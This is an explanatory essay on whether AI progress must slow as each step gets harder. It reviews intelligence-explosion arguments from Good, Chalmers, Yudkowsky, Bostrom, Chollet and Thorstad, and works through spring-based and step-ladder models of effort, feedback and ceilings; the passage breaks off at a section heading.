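# Does AI progress slow because each step is harder than the last? Diminishing returns, step-by-step models and the stretched-spring analogy

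## The argument that harder steps mean slower progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly over the past decade, and forecasters disagree about whether progress will speed up, continue at the same pace or slow down. One common argument is that progress will slow because researchers make the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the last. Some people compare this to a spring, which resists more the further it stretches (Hooke's law). This informal analogy has no standard published source, but philosophers and AI researchers have published several closely related arguments, mostly in debates about whether AI systems that can design better AI systems could set off runaway growth.

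The short version, "it gets harder, so it gets slower", leaves out a good deal. Let *capability* mean how well an AI system performs cognitive tasks, and let a *step* be one increment of capability on some stated scale, such as ten more points on a test. The full argument then goes:

1. Each step of capability needs more work than the last.
2. The work that people and machines supply does not grow fast enough to compensate.
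3. The capability already gained does not help enough with the next gains.
4. The scale that marks off the steps means something, so that one step is comparable with another.

Therefore progress slows: capability gained per year falls.

The conclusion does not follow without the premise about supply, since a step that needs twice the work takes no longer if twice as much work is done each year. The premise about help from earlier gains matters because AI systems now do some of the work of building their successors, and a better system may finish a harder step sooner. The scale must also be meaningful, because otherwise anyone can make a slowdown appear or disappear by changing what counts as one step.

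People who expect very fast progress often accept that the steps get harder. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that runaway growth will happen, but notes that many arguments for it already include falling research productivity in their models. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines recent models with a term for "fishing out", the tendency of easy ideas to run out. In some of these models progress still accelerates, because each gain in an AI system's efficiency is equivalent to adding researchers, which can outweigh the harder search. Showing that steps are getting harder therefore doesn't settle most of the dispute.

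### What goes in and what comes out

The current argument centres on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Their training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After trillions of these fragments, the developer has a base model. Its *pretraining loss* is its average error in predicting text it has not seen. Developers then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to a good result.

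The inputs to capability are *compute* (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model), data, researchers' labour and money. The "work" in the four premises is some mixture of these inputs. The *resistance* at a given level of capability is the amount of input required for the next small gain.

AI capability has no natural unit, so people track it with stand-ins. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score, often the percentage that the model gets right. The *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate, often 50 per cent. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, statistically combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. A year's progress can look small or large even on a single benchmark, since a rise from 98 to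 99 per cent adds one point but halves the errors.

### Falling returns, falling gains and ceilings

People who say that AI progress faces diminishing returns may mean any of several things. Suppose that on some scale each step takes twice as much work as the one before, so that the steps take 1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on. Diminishing returns means only that each unit of work then adds less capability than the last, no matter who does the work or how fast.

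Whether the gain per year falls depends on how fast effort grows. If each step takes twice as much effort as the last, a laboratory that puts in 1 unit of effort a year finishes its first four steps at the end of years 1, 3, 7 and 15. A laboratory that starts at 1 unit and doubles its effort every year finishes one step a year, and one that quadruples its effort every year soon finishes two. Only the first laboratory slows down, although the steps are equally hard for all three.

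None of these laboratories faces a ceiling either, meaning a level that no amount of input can pass. Even the one with the flat budget eventually passes every level. A ceiling might exist in capability itself, for instance because of physical law, or it might exist only in the test. No model can score above 100 per cent on a benchmark, and when scores flatten just below that mark, which is called saturation, they may not show what the model could do on harder questions.

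The phrase "growth rate" adds to the confusion because, as Thorstad notes, it usually refers to percentage change. A system that goes from 1 unit of capability to 2 and then to 3 gains the same amount each time, but its growth rate drops from 100 to 50 per cent. Both "slowing growth" and "steady progress" describe it correctly. From here on, "slowing" means that the yearly gain falls on a stated scale.

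### The explosion and its critics

The harder-steps argument opposes the claim that began the published debate. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But his reasoning doesn't specify how much better each machine would be, so a series of machines that are each only slightly better than their maker would also fit his premises.

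David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing assumption, which he called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If it holds, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and repeating this leads to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers takes the explosion seriously but also described how the thesis could fail. A 10 per cent increase might yield only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These diminishing returns alone would keep intelligence from ever rising more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. If the gains shrink more slowly, say 10, 5, 3.3 and 2.5 per cent (10 divided by the number of the generation), intelligence has no upper limit, although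 it takes some 600 generations to double.

Chalmers called diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to an intelligence explosion. He replied that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very start of computing, when most of the easy discoveries had yet to be made. The objection seems right, because the harder-steps argument is about later returns, and nobody in the debate denies that early returns can be high. Chalmers has a stronger reply, that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of an explosion's effects.

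Chalmers also saw that whether the explosion argument succeeds can depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. If it succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Rescaling also works against the opposite argument, that harder steps mean slower progress, so that argument needs its premise about meaningful steps.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the problem as one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or whether a system that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent gains enough to keep going. Yudkowsky borrowed *k* from reactor physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. In the first self-sustaining man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006,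 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

The "intelligence fizzle", the case with *k* below 1, is roughly the strongest form of the harder-steps argument, though Yudkowsky does not believe it. According to this argument, a steady rise in performance on most interesting tasks in computer science takes exponentially growing computing power, so an AI that invests an amount of work *w* in itself gains only log(*w*). If it adds that gain to its work, it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and the sequence levels off almost at once. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round gives 6.908, the second gives 6.915, and all later rounds together add less than 0.00001. In such a world, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

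Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence against the idea that progress will fizzle out. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain in brainpower were exponentially harder than the last. *Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt that this applies to AI. Evolution could improve brain size, neuron density and calorie supply all at once, whereas an AI cut off from new hardware can improve only its software.

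Even logarithmic returns do not guarantee a fizzle. In the fizzle, the logarithm determines the total gain. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers a case where the *speed* of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence after a time *T* then grows like *T* log(*T*), slightly faster than a straight line, so there is neither an explosion nor a slowdown.

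*Why AI may not foom* gives a threshold for how much harder each step must get for growth to fall below exponential, assuming an AI does all the research on itself with fixed hardware. It sorts the possible improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the AI's software. An AI of twice the quality works twice as fast, so if each tier needs twice the work of the one before, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Growth is slower only if the work more than doubles from tier to tier.

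Even then, the yearly gain need not fall. If the work triples with each tier, each tier takes one and a half times as long as the last but adds twice as much quality, so the gain per year rises by a third. On this scale, the yearly gain falls only when the work more than quadruples. Much of the writing on the subject overlooks the wide range of cases between an explosion and slower progress.

### Recalcitrance, friction and fishing

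The philosopher Nick Bostrom put effort and difficulty into a single ratio in the book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance, or resistance, is the effort currently needed to add one more unit of intelligence. The harder-steps argument describes the case in which recalcitrance grows faster than optimization power. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, treats it as true by definition that the rate of progress equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, so the substantive claims are all guesses about those two quantities.

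Bostrom guessed that recalcitrance would depend on the route to superintelligence. It would rise steeply for better diet and public health, while genetic enhancement would get easier as methods improved and then harder again. For AI, Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around human level, partly because a developer could buy more hardware or let the system read the whole internet. Effort would grow as investors took notice, and then as the system passed what Bostrom called the crossover, after which it would do most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom concluded that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years.

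One participant in the guide's discussion objected that developers would use up cheap hardware and ready-made text on the way to human level, so these easy gains would no longer be available at that point. Language models support this objection as far as text goes, since developers train them on much of the internet from the start. But the objection doesn't address Bostrom's other point, that effort can still grow after the easy gains are gone. That growth, in the numerator of the ratio, is the best argument for fast progress.

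François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, makes the argument closest to the stretched-spring analogy. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an interview clip from the AI Podcast, he said that "exponential progress triggers exponential friction". He illustrated this with a device that measures its own acceleration and drives its engine harder in proportion, but is limited to some top speed by air resistance. In science, Chollet argued, the friction comes from the growing body of knowledge newcomers must absorb, the overhead of coordinating more researchers, and the cost of experiments once the cheap ones have been done. He offered this as an intuition and said it was not a proof.

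Air resistance increases with an object's speed, while a spring's resistance increases with how far it is stretched. An object pushed steadily through air therefore keeps moving at a constant speed, whereas a spring under a steady pull stops stretching. Chollet describes scientific progress as linear, like the motion of the object in air, with the same amount of discovery each decade requiring exponentially growing resources.

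An earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), supports the intuition with two small models. One simulates a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers work one after another with equal amounts of effort available, and each makes the set of remaining discoveries with the highest total importance that this effort allows. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher collected 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet interpreted this as an exponential decline, but the figures fall by 61 per cent and then by 21 per cent, whereas an exponential decline would have the same percentage drop each time.

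The other model describes a self-improving AI. Everything it has learned speeds up its work, but each discovery is worth less than the last by a fixed factor. The total it learns therefore approaches a limit, the speed-up stops growing, and progress per year shrinks toward zero unless someone supplies exponentially growing resources. This result depends mainly on the fixed factor, which caps how much past gains can help with future ones, and whether such a cap exists is the question in dispute. Chollet does state the premise about supply more openly than most sceptics. He says science has kept up linear progress only because its resources grew explosively, and that it will slow when they dwindle.

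In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued more generally that bottlenecks and diminishing returns hold self-improving systems of every kind to linear or S-shaped improvement. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) that a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale falsifies this. The economy has kept compounding because people look for ways round bottlenecks. This refutes the general claim, but it is weaker evidence against the premise that steps get harder, because the world economy also used ever more workers and machines as it grew.

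Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress looks linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies and saw no reason why a single unified AI should have the same failings. The MIRI reply roughly estimates that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, with computers as their only laboratory, progress might go 50 times as fast. This is far less than a thousandfold speedup, but still a large one.

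Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are taken, like fish in a pond that is never restocked. Economists report this pattern in industries from drugs to computer chips. Artificial researchers might cope better with large stocks of knowledge, but fishing-out "is a feature of problems, not agents", so changing who does the research would not remove it. Thorstad adds that even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement, and that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work speeds up without limit and the rest does not speed up at all, the algorithm runs at most ten times faster.

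Thorstad warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue, citing a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it was then. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

The pond argument establishes that the fish get harder to catch, but the number caught each year also depends on how many anglers there are and how skilled they are. Thorstad notes in a footnote that diminishing research productivity concerns how much a fixed amount of research produces, not how much research artificial agents might supply. The essay also argues against a very demanding claim, that intelligence will grow at an exponential or faster rate over many orders of magnitude. At a steady 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to multiply a thousandfold. Thorstad considers that far too slow for an explosion, even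 though the absolute gain would increase every year. He allows that harder ideas may pose no severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

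## What a stretched spring predicts, worked in numbers

With a spring, unlike with AI research, anyone can calculate how much of a forecast comes from rising resistance and how much comes from the way someone pulls. The resistance follows Hooke's law, which the English scientist Robert Hooke published in 1678:

F = kx

Here *x* is the extension (how far the spring has stretched beyond its resting length), *F* is the force holding it there, and *k* is the stiffness, which is constant for any one spring. *A Letter from James Jurin* (1744) states that a spring's "Resistance is proportional to the Space by which it is removed" from its natural position. If a force *p* holds the spring one inch from that position, 2*p* holds it at two inches and 3*p* at three.

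Work, in the physicist's sense, is force multiplied by distance. As the spring stretches from rest to *x*, the force rises evenly from zero to *kx*. It therefore averages ½*kx*, and the total work is

W = ½kx²

Stretching a spring twice as far takes four times the work. Jurin found the same square law for a moving body that strikes a spring. To bend the spring twice as far, the body must give up four times as much *vis viva*, an early measure of the energy of motion.

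Suppose stretching a spring by one step takes 1 unit of work. Stretching it two steps then takes 4 units in total, three steps take 9 and four take 16, so the separate steps take 1, 3, 5 and 7 units. In general, *n* steps take *n*² units. The tenth step takes 19 units, and the first ten together take 100.

This is a mild form of rising resistance. If each step took twice as much work as the last, the tenth would take 512 units and the first ten 1,023. Each step is harder than the last in both cases, but after twenty steps the totals would be 400 units for the spring and more than a million for the doubling steps.

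### One spring, several forecasts

The analogy leaves open whether effort in AI corresponds to force or to work. Returns diminish only if it corresponds to work, because doubling the force doubles the extension. Work is the better match, since researchers' hours, computer time and money are all things that people spend. A yearly budget then corresponds to power, which is work per unit of time, and the resistance at a given extension is *kx*, the work needed per unit of further stretch.

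A constant force nevertheless gives the forecast that many people seem to have in mind. The spring stretches until its own pull balances the force, at

x = F/k

and once any bouncing dies away it stays there. *The Poynting effect* (2020), a paper on elasticity, explains this as energy minimization. The total energy is the energy stored in the spring minus the work done by the force, or ½*kx*² − *Fx*, and it is lowest at exactly this extension. Another hundred years of the same pull would add nothing.

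Something similar would happen in AI if a laboratory trained a new model from scratch every year with the same method, data and amount of computing. The hundredth model would be about as good as the first, because none would build on the others. But laboratories do build on earlier results, so a constant force is a poor description of a research programme.

A spring under constant force in thick oil would creep towards its resting point, covering the same fraction of the remaining distance each year. A self-improving AI would approach a limit in the same way if its gains halved each time, as in Chalmers's first example and in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If the gains shrink more slowly, their total need not have a limit, as *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) points out.

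Constant power also produces shrinking gains without a limit. After *t* years at power *P*, the total work is *Pt*. Setting this equal to ½*kx*² gives

x = √(2Pt/k)

At 1 unit of work a year, the spring reaches one step after one year, two steps after four years, three after nine and ten after a hundred. The yearly gain shrinks from 0.41 of a step in the second year to 0.16 in the tenth and 0.05 in the hundredth, but it never reaches zero.

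To stretch the spring by one step a year, the annual budget must match the cost of each step: 1, 3, 5, 7 units and so on. It has to rise by 2 units a year, which by the fiftieth year is an increase of only about 2 per cent, from 97 units to 99. Because this percentage keeps falling, any budget that grows by a constant percentage will eventually exceed the cost of one step a year.

If the work budget doubles every year, progress speeds up after the second year. Total work after successive years is 1, 3, 7, 15 units and so on, and the extension is the square root of each total. The yearly gain falls from 1 step to 0.73 in the second year, then rises to 0.91 and 1.23 in the next two and keeps growing. The extension reaches about 32 steps after ten years and 64 after twelve, even though the thirty-second step takes 63 times as much work as the first. In the long run total work quadruples every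 two years, so the extension doubles every two years, or grows by about 41 per cent a year.

The laboratory in the earlier example, where each step costs twice as much as the last, gets only one step a year from the same budget because its costs rise faster.

Jurin's moving body is another example of why resistance alone is a poor guide to time. If the body strikes the spring twice as fast, it bends the spring twice as far before stopping, as long as the spring does not close completely. It takes the same time to stop, despite travelling further against stronger resistance, because it arrives with four times the energy.

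### When the extension adds to the pull

So far, the budget has not depended on how far the spring has stretched. In AI, the budget might grow with progress, because better systems can do more of the research and earn more money to pay for it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this feedback and diminishing returns as opposing forces, and we can use the spring to see what happens at different strengths of feedback.

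Suppose the power available is proportional to *x*^*m*, so that each doubling of the extension multiplies the power by 2^*m*. Stretching the spring by a small extra amount takes work equal to *kx* times that amount. The speed is therefore the power divided by *kx*, and dividing *x*^*m* by *x* leaves

dx/dt ∝ x^(m − 1)

where dx/dt is the speed and ∝ means "is proportional to". This is Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance, with particular formulas for the top and the bottom. It is also the standard equation that Toby Ord analyses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, with *m* − 1 as the exponent.

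The springs in the table all start at an extension of 1 and at first gain 0.1 a year, a growth rate of 10 per cent. They differ only in *m*.

| *m* | Effect on power when extension doubles | Extension after 50 years | Gain per year by then | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | 3.3 | 0.03 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| 1 | × 2 | 6 | 0.1 | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | × 2.8 | 12.3 | 0.35 | 2.9% |
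| 2 | × 4 | 148 | 14.8 | 10% |
| 2.5 | × 5.7 | infinite after 20 years | – | – |

When *m* is 0 there is no feedback, and the stretching slows as it does under constant power. When *m* is between 0 and 1, weak feedback makes the slowdown gentler but does not prevent it. At *m* = 1 the power rises as fast as the resistance, and progress is steady. At *m* = 2 growth is exponential, and above 2 the extension becomes infinite in a finite time.

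When *m* is between 1 and 2, the spring's yearly gain rises while its growth rate falls, so people can disagree about whether it is slowing. At *m* = 1.5, the yearly gain more than triples over the fifty years, while the growth rate falls from 10 per cent to less than 3. Economic models of AI progress usually track the growth rate. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), each improvement takes more research effort than the last, but the growth rate falls only if a measure of feedback is below 1. It settles at a constant if the measure equals 1, which corresponds to *m* = 2 for the spring, and keeps rising if the measure is above 1. The growth rate in such a model can therefore fall even as the gains get larger every year.

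Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. They expect the equation to stop describing reality before that point, though it might fit well over a large range first. Reaching infinity would also require the time for each round of improvement to shrink toward zero.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) uses a similar model to argue against an intelligence explosion. In it, optimization power and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, and some of the optimization power comes from outside the system, for example from human researchers. This is the *m* = 1 spring with some extra pulling from people. As intelligence grows, the outside help matters less and the speed of progress approaches a constant.

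Benthall writes that the speed approaches this constant from below, which is true only if effort starts out low relative to resistance. A spring has no resistance at rest, so its speed approaches the constant from above. If the power is 1 + *x* and the resistance is *x*, the speed is 1 + 1/*x*, which is 2 at an extension of 1, 1.1 at an extension of 10 and 1.01 at 100. Someone who measured only from 1 to 10 would see the speed fall by almost half and might expect it to keep falling, when it was about to level out.

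Benthall's conclusion also depends on optimization power and recalcitrance both rising linearly with intelligence. He expects recalcitrance to rise because the easy improvements come first, but that reason doesn't establish a linear rise. And if optimization power grew with the square of intelligence, the same recalcitrance would allow exponential growth.

### A spring that runs out of length

Under Hooke's law, enough work can stretch a spring by any amount. But a real steel coil deforms permanently or breaks when pulled too far. Hooke's law does not describe this because it is an approximation that holds only for moderate stretches.

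To get a ceiling, the formula needs one built in. Polymer physicists use a suitable formula for long chain molecules, which uncoil easily at first but cannot stretch beyond their full length *L*:

F = kx/(1 − x²/L²)

When *x* is small compared with *L*, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1 and this is almost Hooke's law. As *x* approaches *L*, the bottom approaches zero and the force grows without limit. Adding up the force over the distance gives the total work:

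W = −½kL² ln(1 − x²/L²)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The work also becomes infinite at *L*, so no finite amount of work takes the spring that far.

Suppose *L* is 10 steps and the first step again takes about 1 unit. Three steps take 9.4 units in total, compared with 9 for an ordinary spring, and five steps take 28.8, compared with 25. The gap then widens. It takes 166 units to reach 9 steps, 392 to reach 9.9 and 622 to reach 9.99, whereas an ordinary spring reaches 10 steps with 100 units.

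Feedback does not carry the spring past this limit. The power depends on the extension, so if the extension cannot exceed *L*, the power also stops rising. With *m* = 2 and the same starting point as in the table, the spring with a limit reaches 2.6 after ten years, close to the 2.7 of the spring without one. After fifty years, the limited spring is at 9.98 and the other is at 148. The limited spring follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly exponential at first and then flattens.

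The early part of such a curve is therefore little evidence of whether there is a ceiling. A sudden stop can be even harder to foresee. Jurin defined the "Length" of a spring as the greatest distance it can be forced inwards, and treated a spring that closes completely as a separate case. The resistance of such a spring rises in proportion to how far it is compressed until it closes, and then it can move no further.

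Ord makes the same point about economic models of AI. In these models, diminishing returns alone can never halt progress, but only because the formulas are so simple. Slightly more flexible equations easily produce a plateau. People who expect a plateau can use such an equation, but they need to explain what sets the limit and roughly where it is.

A perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments, and it might still fail to predict a chaotic system. Ord also lists ceilings specific to a particular technology. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use its computing power poorly. Training data may also lack information that some skills require.

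Benthall argues that prediction, which he considers essential to intelligence, has limits. A system can at best calculate the implications of its evidence perfectly, and only as fast as its hardware allows. As it approaches either limit, the resistance to further improvement grows without bound, as it does in a chain approaching full stretch. But Benthall finds no upper bound on how much better data could help, and new hardware would raise the limit on speed. The argument shows that a system cannot improve without end by rewriting its own algorithms, but not how close present systems are to that point.

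### Where AI differs from a spring

A stretched spring recoils when released, whereas research results mostly remain. A laboratory that shut for a year would still have its trained models, code and papers when it reopened. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about the work behind capabilities, shows how much keeping earlier results can matter.

In one of its examples, a program reads a growing string of ones and zeros and must report, after each new digit, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. If the program rereads the whole string each time, reporting on a string of *n* digits takes *n* + 1 units of work. If it keeps its last answer and its place in the string, each report takes 2 units, however long the string is. Over the first 100 digits, rereading takes 5,150 units in total, and keeping the last answer and place takes 200.

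Each step takes the same effort from the point the program has already reached, even though the task gets steadily harder when measured from the beginning. A modern AI system would have been extremely hard to build in 1990, but this does not show that the next improvement will be harder than the last one. Supporting the harder-steps argument requires evidence about how much effort the next step takes from the current position.

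Some capabilities do need upkeep. Sunehag considers a group in which each worker suits exactly one role, which can be found only by trial. Matching ten workers to their roles can take 45 trials, and if four leave at once, matching their replacements can take 6 more. The group loses part of its ability when people leave, rather like a spring recoiling slightly.

Heavy upkeep could also produce a plateau, even with no limit on capability. Suppose each step already gained takes 2 units of work a year to maintain. A laboratory that does 20 units of work a year could never pass ten steps, because maintaining ten would take all of that work. This would resemble the spring under constant force. Doing more work each year would still raise the plateau, and Hooke's law provides no estimate of how much upkeep AI research requires.

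A more serious difference is that a spring's stiffness is fixed, while researchers can change their methods. Suppose the first ten steps cost 100 units. Under the spring model, the next ten would cost 300. If researchers keep those first ten steps and find a method that works like a spring with a quarter of the stiffness, the next ten would cost 75. If better methods halved the stiffness every year, a constant budget would produce exactly the same progress as a budget that doubled every year while methods stayed the same.

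Sunehag says a new method typically follows an S-shaped path. Progress is slow at first, speeds up as more people use the method, and then slows as its opportunities run out. Another method may then start a new period of fast progress. A spring does not match the slow start, because its first step is always the easiest.

Defenders of the analogy can reasonably reply that finding new methods also takes work, and that good methods may become scarcer, as Thorstad's argument about the fish pond suggests. In that case resistance might rise for AI research as a whole even though each new method temporarily lowers it. But the spring would then have to represent the whole series of methods, including the effort of finding them. How quickly that effort grows has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from how a metal spring behaves.

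Sunehag separates the human work in AI research from the machine work and notes that if the two run fully in parallel, the slower one determines how long an improvement takes. Suppose one improvement takes 100 days of human work and 10 days of machine work, and the next takes 50 and 40. The second needs four times as much computing but takes half as long. If a third needs 25 days of human work and 160 of machine work, it takes 160 days, because machine work is now the slower part. Progress can therefore speed up for a while as machines take over human work, then slow down if computing power doesn't keep up.

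Sunehag argues more generally that progress can accelerate in calendar time even when comparable improvements need more total work. More people and machines can work in parallel, and shared results save them from repeating what others have done. Writing, printing and computer networks all helped in this way.

Finally, capability, unlike extension, has no physical unit. If someone measured a spring by the square of its extension, each unit would take the same amount of work and the diminishing returns would disappear. That would be an odd choice for a real spring, which is naturally measured in inches, but in AI it is often unclear which scale is the natural one. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in standard Elo ratings but exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

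### What the analogy gets right

The analogy is right that progress slows when effort is constant and resistance rises, because speed is the effort per year divided by the resistance. This is true of every spring in this section, whether or not it follows Hooke's law, and of any other process in which each step takes more effort than the last, provided that past gains do not add to the effort.

The effect can also be quick. If the spring's yearly budget doubles until the tenth year and then stays flat, the spring gains 9.4 steps in the tenth year, 7.2 in the eleventh and only 3.3 in the twentieth. By then it has reached 78 steps, compared with 1,024 if the budget had kept doubling. Anyone who expects spending on AI to level off, and doubts that better methods or help from AI will make up the difference, has good reason to expect a slowdown.

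A forecast for AI based on the analogy needs a rule for how fast the effort per step rises. Hooke's law describes metal coils, and the effort per step in AI could rise much more slowly or much faster. The forecast also needs a path for future spending and computing power, an estimate of how strongly better AI speeds up AI research, and a scale for counting the steps.

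## Models that count progress in successive steps

Several models of AI progress divide capability into successive steps, each with its own cost, instead of using the smooth resistance of a spring. To find how many steps a laboratory has completed by a given date, a forecaster adds up the costs in order, starting with the first step, until the total matches everything the laboratory has spent. The cost of each step and the laboratory's spending over time together determine the pace of progress.

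The most common schedule is geometric, which means that each step costs a fixed multiple of the one before. If the multiple is 2, the first *n* steps cost 2^*n* − 1 units in total, hence the 1,023 units for ten steps in the comparison with the spring. With constant spending of 1 unit a year, the number of steps after *t* years is

n = log₂(t + 1)

This is logarithmic progress. Each new step takes a year longer than all the earlier steps together, so the eleventh alone takes 1,024 years.

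Doubling the spending every year keeps the pace at one step a year, as in the earlier example. More generally, if each step costs *q* times as much as the last and spending grows *g*-fold a year, the pace settles at

steps per year = log g / log q

If each step costs ten times as much as the last and spending quadruples every year, a laboratory completes about 0.6 steps a year, or one every 20 months. A larger cost increase per step makes progress slower, but the pace stays constant as long as spending keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

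When spending stops growing, progress slows much more sharply than it does for a spring. Suppose each step costs a laboratory twice as much as the last, and the laboratory doubles its spending every year until it reaches 512 units in the tenth year, then holds it there. It completed one step a year while spending was doubling, but the next three steps take 2, 4 and 8 years.

Some formal models contain a geometric ladder in a less visible form. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), software efficiency *S* (how much an AI system achieves with a given amount of computing) improves at the rate

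dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

where *R* is research output per year and β is the difficulty exponent. It follows that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much research as the last. METR's range for β is 0.3 to 1, so each doubling takes between 1.2 and 2 times as much research as the one before.

The model's median date for AI to do more than 99 per cent of AI research and development is nevertheless 2032. Even with β at 0.9, when each doubling takes almost 1.9 times as much research as the last, the date moves only to 2034. The inputs grow fast enough to make up for most of the extra difficulty. In the model, human labour doubles and computing power grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029, and people concentrate on whatever AI cannot yet do. METR describes its parameter values as educated guesses, so the dates are very uncertain.

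### A doubling for every gain

The idea of a geometric ladder predates today's language models. A 2010 LessWrong post proposed a general rule, the "curve of capability", that each significant gain takes a doubling of resources. Adding 2,048 megabytes of memory to a PC of that time felt like about the same improvement as adding half a megabyte to a 1980s Amiga, though the PC upgrade was four thousand times as large. Chess programs gained roughly the same number of rating points from each doubling of computing power. A programmer given two years instead of one can write a noticeably better program, but adding a single day to a year makes no noticeable difference.

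Commenters noticed that "the same gain from each doubling" is ambiguous. If each doubling of resources adds the same amount of capability, capability grows with the logarithm of resources. If each doubling raises capability by the same percentage, capability follows a power law, in which multiplying resources by a fixed factor always multiplies capability by another fixed factor.

The difference becomes large after many doublings. Suppose a system starts at 1 unit of capability and its resources double ten times, to 1,024 times the original amount. If each doubling adds 1 unit, capability reaches 11. If each doubling adds 41 per cent, just as doubling the work done on a spring increases its extension by 41 per cent, capability reaches 32. If each doubling also doubles capability, it reaches 1,024. On a constant budget, the first system's progress slows almost to a stop, while the last improves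 at a steady pace.

The post's author replied that the rule was a power law and gave chip design as the clearest example, because doublings of input had produced doublings of output. But the chess example is logarithmic when progress is measured in rating points. The rule seems to fit so many cases partly because it doesn't specify a scale for measuring gains.

The rule also describes progress with a given method, and a better method can make the remaining steps far easier than the old one would suggest. In the 1990s, the strongest programs for the board game Go gained little or nothing from faster processors. Programmers then adopted Monte Carlo tree search, and each doubling of computing power began to help, as it did in chess. Another commenter cited RSA-129, a 129-digit number that cryptographers published in 1977 as a factoring challenge. Estimates at the time ran to quadrillions of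 years, but volunteers factored it in 1994, largely because mathematicians had found better algorithms.

### Ranking improvements by gain and difficulty

*Why AI may not foom* gives a reason why the work required would rise. It describes each possible improvement by two numbers, the factor by which it multiplies performance and the work it takes. A self-improving AI first makes the improvements that raise performance most for the work involved, which leaves those that raise it less. The doubling tiers described earlier are consecutive groups of improvements in this order.

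Suppose the first two improvements multiply performance by 1.5 and 1.33 and take 10 days of work each. Together they double performance in 20 days. Each of the next three multiplies performance by 1.26 and takes 15 days of work, so the second doubling takes 45 days at the original speed. An AI that works twice as fast after the first doubling would finish the second in 22.5 days, slightly longer than the 20 days the first took.

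The essay ranks improvements by dividing the gain factor by the difficulty, which can put them in the wrong order. An improvement that multiplies performance by 1.01 for 1 unit of work ranks above one that doubles performance for 10 units, although ten of the small improvements together add only about 10 per cent. Dividing the logarithm of the gain factor by the difficulty corrects the order.

A bigger problem is that nobody has a complete list of the possible improvements. The essay acknowledges this, comparing the quality of later tiers to the question of whether an efficient algorithm exists for some task. Researchers can rank only the improvements they already know about, so one that takes few resources and yields a large gain may turn up late. A single discovery could also cover several tiers at once.

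The essay tries to estimate the speed of progress by imagining an AI, built in 2080 after 80 years of research, that matches all the world's AI researchers combined. Each year this AI adds one year's worth of research to a stock of 80, a growth rate of about 1.3 per cent, so its software quality doubles in a little under 60 years. But measuring quality in years of research counts every past year as an equal step, which guarantees a low growth rate at the start. METR's model instead starts with software efficiency that was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, doubling about every five months.

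### When each doubling takes less time, or more

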